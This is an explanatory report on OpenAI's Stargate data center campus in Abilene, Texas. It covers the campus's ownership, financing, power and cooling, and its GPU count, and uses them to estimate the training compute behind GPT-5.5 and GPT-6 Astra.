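# OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene and the training runs it could support

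## How a data center's power and chips set the size of a training run

Stargate Abilene is a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, and the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program to secure computing for its AI models. The developer Crusoe built the campus, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips in it, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI trains its flagship models there. It trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, according to its April post *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

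The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on both the number of GPUs and how long they run, so 20,000 GPUs running for three months do more arithmetic than 100,000 of the same GPUs running for a week. When a company does not publish the total, analysts estimate it by starting from the chips and the electricity that powers them.

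### GPUs, racks and H100-equivalents

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model requires. OpenAI says that Abilene runs Nvidia's GB200 systems, which come in racks called GB200 NVL72. According to Nvidia, each rack holds 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and the links between the GPUs carry 130 terabytes per second in total. Those links are so fast that software can treat the rack almost as one very large GPU. Traffic between racks goes over a slower network.

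Crusoe (2025) announced that each Abilene building could operate up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so this literally means 3.6 million GPUs per building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute builds its database of large data centers, notes that industry sources who write this way usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Only the smaller number fits the building's power capacity. The computing equipment in one building can draw about 103 megawatts (MW), which is roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU for 50,000 GPUs. For 3.6 million, it would be 29 watts each, far too little to run them.

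Data centers hold different generations of chips, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100, an older Nvidia GPU, peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A GPU in a GB200 rack peaks at 5 × 10¹⁵, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, so it counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a full rack counts as about 182. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the campus's computing capacity at 1.02 million H100-equivalents on November 1, 2026, or about 400,000 physical GPUs.

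The conversion is based only on peak arithmetic speed, not memory or networking, so it can understate a newer chip's performance. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a March 2026 technical report by Nvidia engineers, reports that a GB200 GPU did 2.8 times as much work per second as an H100 when training the same large model.

### Why the same site is 824 MW and 1.2 GW

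IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For Abilene, the 824 MW figure is IT power and the 1.2 gigawatt (GW) figure is facility power.

The lower number is derived from Oracle's September 2026 earnings call. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes the company as saying that six of the eight buildings made up 618 MW and 75% of total capacity, which implies 824 MW for all eight, or 103 MW each. The higher number is Crusoe's figure for the campus's "total power capacity", and it matches the size of the grid connection. Epoch AI compared six sources on facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Eight buildings at 147 MW come to 1,176 MW, which is consistent with Crusoe's figure.

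The ratio of facility power to IT power is about 1.4 at the peak. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness (PUE) and usually give it as an annual average. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives a design average of 1.2 to 1.3 for the company's data centers. A peak of 1.4 is consistent with that average because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days, and the site needs enough capacity for those days.

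Less than half of the site's power reaches the GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a server in a GB200 system draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, since it also contains CPUs, memory and links. Switches and management machines multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses by 1.4. At full load, the site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which get about 41% of the total.

Run backwards, the same arithmetic is how an analyst gets from a power figure to a chip count:

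number of GPUs = IT power ÷ (power per GPU × 1.53 × 1.14)

Dividing facility power by the same per-GPU figure would overstate the number of chips by about 40%. Both power figures are also capacities, and data centers usually draw less. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption across the data centers it covers is 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Four kinds of work for the same chips

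A GPU at Abilene can do four kinds of work, and only some of its hours go to training runs for models that are released to the public.

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The workload is steady and the batches are uniform, so engineers can tune it closely.

In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, so the chips alternate between running the model and updating it. Nvidia's engineers describe systems that keep both programs on the same GPUs and move one out of memory while the other works. Attempts vary greatly in length, which makes it hard to keep every chip busy. The longest in a batch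 may reach 128,000 tokens (word fragments) or even a million, while the average is a quarter to half of the maximum.

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pre-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, or 3.75% of the computing in its pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Some evidence suggests that the best share of reinforcement learning rises with scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then, with reinforcement learning, on chess puzzles. They tried many ways of splitting a fixed computing budget between the two stages. For a model with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the share of reinforcement learning in the best split rose from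 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Chess models of that size are very different from GPT-6 Astra, so the percentages should not be applied to it. The upward trend still matters for the size of a training run because runs with more reinforcement learning tend to get less arithmetic out of each GPU-hour.

The third use is experiments. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that this work also tends to use GPUs less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

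Companies also use GPUs for inference, which is running a finished model, mostly to answer users. Inference needs no special site, and the racks that train a model one month can serve it the next, so a company with a fixed number of GPUs has to choose how many to use for each.

### The formula

The total for a run is a product of four terms:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

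**Number of GPUs.** This is the number working on the run, which may be far below the number on the site.

**Peak speed** depends on the chip and on how many bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. Halving the bits from 16 to 8 roughly doubles the peak but reduces precision. Nvidia lists a GB200 rack at 360 petaFLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 720 for 8-bit (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). Those figures assume "sparsity", in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Training runs generally don't use it, so the usable peaks are half as high, at 180 and 360 for the rack, or 2.5 and 5 for each GPU. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

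No real training run reaches the chips' peak speed. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and some of their work is bookkeeping that doesn't count as model arithmetic. The losses are greatest in mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, the model in Nvidia's benchmark, has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The sub-networks sit on different GPUs, and moving tokens between them can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. In a GB200 rack, that traffic can stay on the fast internal links. In Nvidia's tests, the bottleneck then moved to the CPUs, which couldn't issue work fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

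Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical utilization of large training runs. Recent measurements on Blackwell chips are often lower, but the percentage depends on which peak is used. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,048 teraFLOP (10¹² FLOP) per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200 GPUs with 8-bit numbers, which is 21% of the 8-bit peak or 42% of the 16-bit peak. Some engineers measure 8-bit training against the 16-bit peak so that they can compare all their configurations against the same peak, as in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). A utilization figure therefore has to be used with the peak it was measured against. Applying 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak to the 8-bit peak would double the estimated size of a run.

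Nvidia's number also comes from a tuned benchmark on a few racks, whereas long training runs stop and restart. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of the 16-bit peak for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell GPU, and 18% when the slow warm-up after each restart is included. The figure is lower still for reinforcement learning. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pre-training on an older chip. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the real figure.

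Oracle reported on its September call that GPU utilization was 97.9%. The company was discussing contract renewals and the resale of capacity, so the figure almost certainly means the share of its GPUs that customers were renting, which is unrelated to utilization as this section uses the term.

Calculating the size of a training run requires its length in seconds, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Large runs take months, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes two to nine.

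A second way to estimate the total requires no hardware data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so multiplying 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens gives the FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI prefers this method when those numbers are available, because it avoids guessing at utilization. The method doesn't work for a model whose developer keeps both numbers secret.

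### One rack for one day

Take a single GB200 NVL72 rack and suppose that it trains a model at the speed of Nvidia's benchmark. With the 8-bit peak, the calculation is

72 GPUs × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.21 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

With the 16-bit peak it is

72 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.42 × 86,400 ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The answers agree because the rack did the same work. At its full 8-bit peak, the rack would perform 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in a day, nearly five times as much. A less optimized run would fall below the benchmark, to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day if each GPU only reached the Beam report's average of about 405 teraFLOP per second. So even when the chip, the number of GPUs and the duration are known, utilization alone can change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

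### GPT-4 as a yardstick

The usual comparison for totals of this size is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The single rack would need about 3,070 days, or more than eight years, to do that much computation. About 32 racks, with 2,300 GPUs in total, could do it in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, if they sustained the benchmark speed.

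The figure of 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for GPT-4's training run is an estimate based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI cites it as an example of its "speculative" class, in which the true value may be up to 31 times higher or lower. Later comparisons with GPT-4 use this estimate, which may not match OpenAI's records.

A data center's capacity is a rate, measured in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents, while a training run's size is a total number of FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month at 16-bit precision, or around 70 in the time the original took. This doesn't show that anyone has done a run 70 times the size of GPT-4's there, because the owner could use the site for dozens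 of smaller runs, for experiments or to serve users. At Abilene, 100,000 GPUs would fill about a quarter of the finished campus, but OpenAI mentioned "more than" that number for GPT-6 Astra, so the actual share could be higher.

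## The Abilene campus: who built it, how it is powered and what it holds

### Who owns what

Several companies own parts of the Stargate campus. Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land, secured the grid connection and manages the site's electricity. Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center. Crusoe (2026) described this arrangement in July, when it and Lancium announced a second campus, organized the same way, in Childress County, Texas. Crusoe's lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright negotiated its ground lease for the Abilene land.

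Oracle rents the finished buildings and fills them with its own GPUs, which OpenAI uses through Oracle's cloud service. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), published by the investors' lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, identifies the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler" (a very large cloud company) with a long-term lease of the whole campus. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, lists Oracle as the leaseholder, and Sacra, a research site for investors, gives the term as 15 years. Until a building is complete and fit for use, Crusoe and its investors pay for construction. Oracle spends no cash on it before then, and buys the equipment afterward, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*.

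The campus appears in Texas state records as Longhorn Data Center. Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, notified the state's environmental regulator that the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association was the site's new owner as of June 24, 2025. The previous permit holder was Abilene DC 1, LLC. Both of the association's contacts on the forms used Crusoe email addresses.

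### From a planned Microsoft lease to Stargate

Work in Abilene began before Stargate existed. Crusoe (2024) announced the project in July 2024 as a 200 MW data center on a Lancium campus with room for 1.2 GW, without naming a customer. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the original plan was for Oracle to lease the site and rent it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing at the time.

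In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. The partners were companies, but *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*, a Kirkland & Ellis press release from the same month, calls Stargate a "federal government initiative".

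Abilene became Stargate's first site. Ten buildings were under construction and another ten would follow, according to the announcement as described in Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus*. Crusoe was building only two at the time, and it added six more in March. Data Center Dynamics then wrote that the lease was "believed to have transferred over to Stargate", but Crusoe declined to comment on whether the new buildings were for the venture. By September 2025 the customer was no longer in doubt, and Crusoe was calling Abilene Stargate's flagship campus. The terms on which Microsoft dropped out of the arrangement are less clear, because the account of its planned lease comes from press reports rather than a published contract.

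### Paying for the buildings

Most of the money for the buildings was borrowed. In October 2024, Crusoe announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to pay for the first two buildings (Crusoe, 2024). JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for them. In May 2025, the partners extended the venture to the other six buildings and put its total size at $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025). JPMorgan led a second loan, of $7.1 billion.

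Sacra gives the totals as $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, so lenders supplied about two-thirds of the money. (The two loans add up to $9.4 billion, and Sacra does not explain the small difference.) In both phases, the tenant had leased the entire project by the time the deal closed, so the lenders could lend against long-term rent. Wilson (2025), in *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development*, reported that Lancium separately secured $600 million in debt financing for its campuses, beginning with Abilene.

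Oracle's GPUs are a further cost. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the campus at $31.2 billion as of November 2026, or $3.9 billion per building. That is about twice the joint venture's $15 billion, so it presumably includes the chips. Subtracting the $15 billion would leave about $16 billion for computing equipment, or $40,000 per GPU, but that estimate is shaky. Epoch AI's total works out at $38 million per megawatt of IT power, the same rate as the $25.5 billion in its *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, which covers the campus next door that Microsoft took over. Both totals therefore look like a standard price multiplied by power, so neither is evidence of what Oracle paid.

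### Construction from 2024 to 2026

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. They finished the first shell by December, and Crusoe started on the other six buildings in March 2025. By May, about 3,000 people were working on the site each day. The finished buildings are nearly identical, with four data halls and around 490,000 square feet each.

Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025. On September 30, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was "up and running" and that the campus had begun early training and inference work. It also said it had energized the first two buildings within a year of starting construction. An energized building has electricity but does not necessarily have 50,000 working GPUs. According to Epoch AI, only the first building was fully working in September, and the second followed in late December.

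The buildings went up much faster than the computers were installed. Crusoe completed the frame of the eighth and last building in November 2025, according to W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). Only one building was fully working at that point. A second followed, but no more did until about May 2026. The pace then picked up, and on September 10 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer.

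| Buildings | Fully working from | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Estimate, close to a company announcement |
| 2 | about December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Estimate from a state filing and satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | about May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Estimate from satellite images and an Oracle post |
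| 5 and 6 | by September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | about November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call, and as of early December 2026 neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have announced that those buildings are working. The latest disclosed capacity is therefore 618 MW, and the 824 MW total is an estimate of what the campus can run today. Crusoe originally expected to energize all eight buildings by mid-2026.

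### How Epoch AI dates a building

Epoch AI judges the state of the campus from satellite and drone images, government filings, company statements and a model that estimates power use from the cooling equipment outside a building. Its analysts look for cleared land, then a roof, then chillers (the machines that cool the water), and finally the disappearance of trucks and building materials. They also look for parked cars, because a building that has just opened has many workers in it.

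An image from September 26, 2025, showed trucks and construction equipment still around the second building. By January 15 it looked as finished as the first, so its working date had to fall between the two. Epoch AI used December 24, which a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gave as the expected completion date for the building's four data halls.

When no filing or statement gives a date, Epoch AI estimates one by comparing buildings. In March 2026 the eighth building looked roughly as the third had in September 2025. Epoch AI reasoned that the third building had needed seven more months, until April, to start operating, so it expected the eighth to start by early November. But its timeline now has the third building starting on May 23, nearly eight months after that stage. With the newer date, the same reasoning would put the eighth building's start at about November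 18. The correction is small, but it shows that the estimate for the last two buildings is rough.

The method produced a larger error in the spring. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, estimated that four of the eight buildings were working, with 0.6 GW of facility power and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, and the fourth had passed the completion date in its state filing. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction that same day, which moved the start of the third and fourth buildings from April 1 to late May and that of the last two from July to November.

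The April report overstated the working capacity by a factor of two because satellite images show a building's roof and chillers but not the racks inside, and installing, cabling and testing 50,000 GPUs takes months. The March image did show one sign of the lower capacity, which was that fewer cars were parked beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two.

Oracle's delivery figures offer a check on the corrected dates. Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200 GPUs by the time Oracle reported its results for the quarter that ended in November 2025, according to Converge Digest. On the September 2026 call, which Constellation Research quotes, Oracle said it had delivered 131,000 GPUs there between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 for March to May. Adding up the three figures gives

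96,000 + 69,000 + 131,000 = 296,000 GPUs,

which is very close to six buildings with 50,000 each. It also leaves little room for deliveries between December and February. That fits the timeline, because the first 96,000 GPUs were nearly enough to fill the first two buildings, and the third did not open until about May.

By the end of May, however, the running total was only about 165,000 GPUs, enough for a little over three buildings if each holds 50,000. In that case, the fourth building was probably not full until June or later, and Epoch AI's corrected date of May 23 is still a few weeks early.

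### Grid power, gas turbines and wind

The campus has two substations, which convert high-voltage power from the grid for use on site. The smaller one (200 MW) dates from 2022, before Crusoe's project, and its owner expanded it in 2024. Epoch AI considers it large enough for the first two buildings, but by its figures they can draw 294 MW at their peak, including cooling and losses. So either the expansion added a good deal of capacity or the buildings needed another source of power on the hottest days. The larger substation (1 GW) was unfinished in September 2025, nearly done in January 2026 and complete in images from late July. Together the two match the 1.2 GW grid connection that Crusoe announced in 2025.

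Crusoe also built a gas-fired power plant beside the second building. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists it at 360.5 MW, up from the 300 MW investors first described. Five of its ten turbines are GE Vernova machines of 34.1 MW each, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's public notice *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. The other five, made by Solar Turbines, supply the remaining 190 MW. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that construction took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026.

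The plant's purpose is not entirely clear. Crusoe has described it since March 2025 as a back-up supply, but the plant's permits allow it to run continuously. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have been the main source of power for training runs until the full grid connection was ready, and then switched to back-up. This would make sense because a training run saves its progress at intervals and can restart from the last save, so it can tolerate an interruption more easily than a service with millions of users.

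Some evidence suggests that the turbines ran before the large substation was finished. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that journalists filmed the plant with a thermal camera in late March 2026 and found one of the ten turbines operating. That turbine may only have been running as a test, and it supplies at most 38 MW, about a quarter of what a single building can draw. Epoch AI wrote in April that the campus was using both gas and grid power. Records of the turbines' operating hours would show how much they contributed.

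Even as a back-up, the 360 MW plant could carry only about two and a half of the campus's buildings at full load. The campus also has 62 diesel generators. The permit change described in the TCEQ notice would let the five GE Vernova turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each, which would help if the gas supply failed.

Crusoe has applied to build much more generating capacity. Floodlight reported in the spring of 2026 that the developers were seeking a permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Global Energy Monitor lists the planned addition at 1,398 MW, with a start in 2027, which matches 41 turbines of 34.1 MW each. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for this second permit states that the additional power is for "onsite consumption in data center buildings".

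With the existing plant, the total would be about 1.76 GW, well above the 1.2 GW that the eight buildings can draw. Some of the new power may be for the neighboring campus, where OpenAI and Oracle once planned to expand. Cleanview connects the plan to Crusoe's orders for 29 GE Vernova turbines totaling nearly 1 GW, although Crusoe did not say where it would install them.

The developers' use of minor permits for the first ten turbines and the diesel generators is controversial. A large new source of air pollution normally needs a major permit, which requires an environmental review and a public comment period. Minor permits require neither, and regulators usually grant them to businesses such as dry cleaners and gas stations. The developers' permits allow the equipment to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants.

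Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that the developers should have put the whole project into a single application. The Texas regulator did not answer specific questions about the site but said it only issues permits that comply with state and federal rules. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the plant, learned about the data center only after construction had started.

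Crusoe wrote in May 2025 that cheap and abundant wind energy "factored heavily into site selection" for the Abilene campus. It has also said that its connection to the Texas grid lets it draw mainly on renewable energy. But a grid connection does not reserve the output of nearby wind farms, and the campus needs power around the clock, so other plants on the grid have to supply it on still nights. Lancium's 2025 plan includes large batteries and solar panels on the campus side of the meter, which could cover some of those hours.

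### Cooling without evaporation

Almost all the electricity a GPU uses becomes heat. At Abilene, a liquid absorbs the heat directly from the chips, flows out of the building through sealed pipes, releases the heat to the outside air with the help of chillers, and returns to the racks. This closed loop reuses the same water, while older designs often let some of it evaporate in cooling towers, which is cheap but constantly uses up water. The buildings can also use air cooling for equipment that produces less heat.

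OpenAI says the first fill of each building's cooling system takes roughly two Olympic swimming pools of water. At about 2.5 million liters per pool, that would be 5 million liters per building and 40 million for the campus. After that, OpenAI, the campus's customer, forecasts that the finished campus's entire cooling system will use about as much water in a year as four average households. The forecast excludes any water that power stations use to generate the campus's electricity.

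Chillers save water but use more power than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer. This is partly why the campus needs 1.2 GW to run 824 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI gives the same explanation for its high estimate of facility power at another Stargate site in Texas.

### How many GPUs, and which ones

Published counts of the GPUs at Abilene range from 64,000 to 450,000. Much of the spread comes from counting at different stages of the project.

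The lowest number, 64,000 GPUs, is an early target. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps public notes on large AI systems, lists it as the number expected at Abilene by 2026. Oracle had passed it by the end of November 2025, with more than 96,000. Lockwood's notes also list "up to" 50,000 GPUs for each of the eight buildings, so 64,000 was never meant as the size of the finished campus.

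In July 2024, Crusoe wrote that each building would be able to hold up to 100,000 GPUs. By March 2025, it had halved that number to 50,000. Crusoe did not explain the change, but the likely reason is that newer chips need more power. With 200 MW for the first phase of two buildings, the original number would have left 1 kilowatt for each GPU, and a GB200 GPU needs about twice as much.

With 50,000 GPUs in each of its eight buildings, the campus would have 400,000 GPUs in about 5,600 racks. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 1.02 million H100-equivalents on that total. At 8-bit precision, the campus would have a peak speed of 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second.

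*Stargate Abilene*, by gentic.news, gives the highest count, 450,000 GPUs in 6,250 racks. At the 120 kilowatts per rack that gentic.news assumes, they would draw 750 MW, so in theory the campus has enough power for them. But Crusoe's September 2025 announcement, one of the sources gentic.news cites, gives only "hundreds of thousands", and Oracle's deliveries suggest a lower number. The first six buildings hold 296,000 GPUs, or about 49,000 each, and at that rate all eight would hold about 395,000. The best estimate for the full campus is therefore about 400,000, of which Oracle had delivered about three-quarters by September 2026.

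Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI have all referred to GB200 systems at Abilene, while Lockwood's notes mention the B200. Both names refer to the same GPU, because a GB200 is a module that combines two B200 GPUs with one ordinary processor. The power supply rules out reading "50,000 GB200s" as 100,000 GPUs or as 50,000 whole racks. Epoch AI also lists the newer B300, but only as an estimate, and OpenAI mentioned only GB200 systems when it described the site in April 2026. Any newer chips would most likely be in the last buildings to open.

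Training also depends on how many of these GPUs can work together. In March 2025, Crusoe planned to connect up to 50,000 in each building on a single network. In September, it announced one network for hundreds of thousands of GPUs across all eight buildings. Oracle (2025) calls the underlying system Zettascale10 and advertises a peak of 16 zettaFLOPS, or 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. That is about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Abilene, but it is the maximum for clusters that span several data centers and draw multiple gigawatts. A run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the number OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra, would not fit in one Abilene building, so it had to use the network between buildings.

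## Two models trained at Abilene: GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has disclosed where it trained GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and roughly how many GPUs it used for Astra, but not how much computation either run took. It released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and Astra on September 3. OpenAI gave the location of the Astra run, its largest so far, only as "its Stargate site in Texas", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. That site is almost certainly Abilene, where OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5.

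### GPT-5.5 and the dispute over its pre-training

OpenAI was using the campus long before it released either model. In July 2025, a month after the first GB200 racks arrived, it announced that it had begun early training and inference work on them. Thompson's *GPT-6* (2026), a running collection of public statements and estimates about OpenAI's models, reproduces the announcement.

The first sign of a flagship model came in March 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that OpenAI was training a model "right now" in Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He described a researcher typing one command, after which an "unbelievable number of GPUs" began a single huge computation. He also said that extreme weather had brought the site down "for a little while".

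Altman did not name the model. GPT-5.5 fits the date better than GPT-6, which Thompson suggests he meant. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after the speech, and by Thompson's own timeline the model, known internally as "Spud", finished training in March.

When GPT-5.5 came out, Nvidia wrote that it and OpenAI had jointly brought up the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks, and that this cluster had completed several large training runs. It called GPT-5.5 "the product of that infrastructure running at full strength". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 from start to finish on 100,000 GPUs.

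A day later, SemiAnalysis analysts Kan, Nanos and Kruse and their co-authors rejected that reading in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (2026). They wrote that the training on this cluster was "post-training (RL) only" and that it "never achieved that scale". Post-training is everything that follows pre-training, and here it means reinforcement learning. On their account, OpenAI pre-trained the model elsewhere or on fewer GPUs, and used the big cluster only for post-training.

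The second half of that objection, about scale, is well supported. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-5.5 cannot have used more than that. The building timeline implies about the same limit, because only two buildings were fully working when GPT-5.5 went on sale. The campus was also being used for other work, so the GPT-5.5 run probably used well under 100,000 GPUs for much of the time.

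It is harder to settle whether pre-training took place in Abilene. Kan and colleagues give no source for their claim, but the hardware and the dates make it plausible. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which is where the new racks improve most on the previous generation. Nvidia claims they generate up to 50 times as many tokens per second per megawatt, far more than the gain in ordinary training. The second building was not fully working until late December, only about three months before GPT-5.5 finished. That is enough time for a large reinforcement learning stage, but tight for pre-training followed by reinforcement learning.

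OpenAI's statements do not contradict this account. Brockman said in April that he thought of Spud as "a new base, as a new pre-train", according to Thompson, but he did not say where OpenAI pre-trained it. Altman's "one huge computation" sounds more like pre-training, although a reinforcement learning run can also start with a single command. A company could also say that it trained a model in Abilene if it pre-trained the model elsewhere and finished it there.

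OpenAI's accounts of the hardware also differ slightly. In *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had designed the model for, trained it with and served it on both GB200 and GB300 systems. The GB300 is a later version of the rack. OpenAI's description of Abilene six days later mentions only GB200s. Some of the training may have happened at another site, or OpenAI may have used the GB300s only to serve users, since the GPT-5.5 statement doesn't separate the hardware used for training from the hardware used for serving.

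### Guesses about the size of GPT-5.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's parameter count, so outsiders estimate its size from its price. Kan and colleagues report that OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4 and slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They call GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first new pre-training scale-up since GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If prices follow the cost of running a model, and that cost follows the number of active parameters, then GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than GPT-5.4 and may be close in size to Opus 4.7.

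Both assumptions are weak. GPUs were scarce in the spring of 2026, and a company short of capacity can raise prices without making its models bigger. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens per task than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI could charge more per token without making each task much more expensive. OpenAI did give one hint that GPT-5.5 is larger. It wrote in the launch post that larger models are often slower to serve but that GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's speed per token, which would be an odd comparison if the two models were the same size.

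The amount of training is equally uncertain, but the timeline allows a rough ceiling for reinforcement learning in Abilene. Suppose that 100,000 GPUs worked on it for 90 days, nearly the whole time between the opening of the second building and the end of March. Denain and Wu's assumption for reinforcement learning was 5–20% utilization, on an older chip. Applied to the GB200's 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, this gives

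100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × (0.05 to 0.20) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is 5 to 20 times the estimate for all of GPT-4's training. If Kan and colleagues are right that the run never reached 100,000 GPUs, the figure for this stage is lower. Pre-training would add to it, but there is no public information about how many GPUs pre-training used or how long it took.

### How Astra fits the buildings

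The number of GPUs is better documented for Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "~100K+", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). PC Gamer takes this to mean racks, but the whole campus holds only about 5,600 racks, so Huang clearly meant GPUs. His tilde suggests that the true number is close to 100,000 rather than, say, 180,000.

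A run on 100,000 GPUs would fill two of the eight buildings, which together have 206 MW of IT power and 255,000 H100-equivalents of compute. This is an inference from the GPU count, because OpenAI has not said which buildings it used or when. Oracle had delivered almost 300,000 GPUs to the campus by the end of August, so the run would have used about a third of the chips there when it finished.

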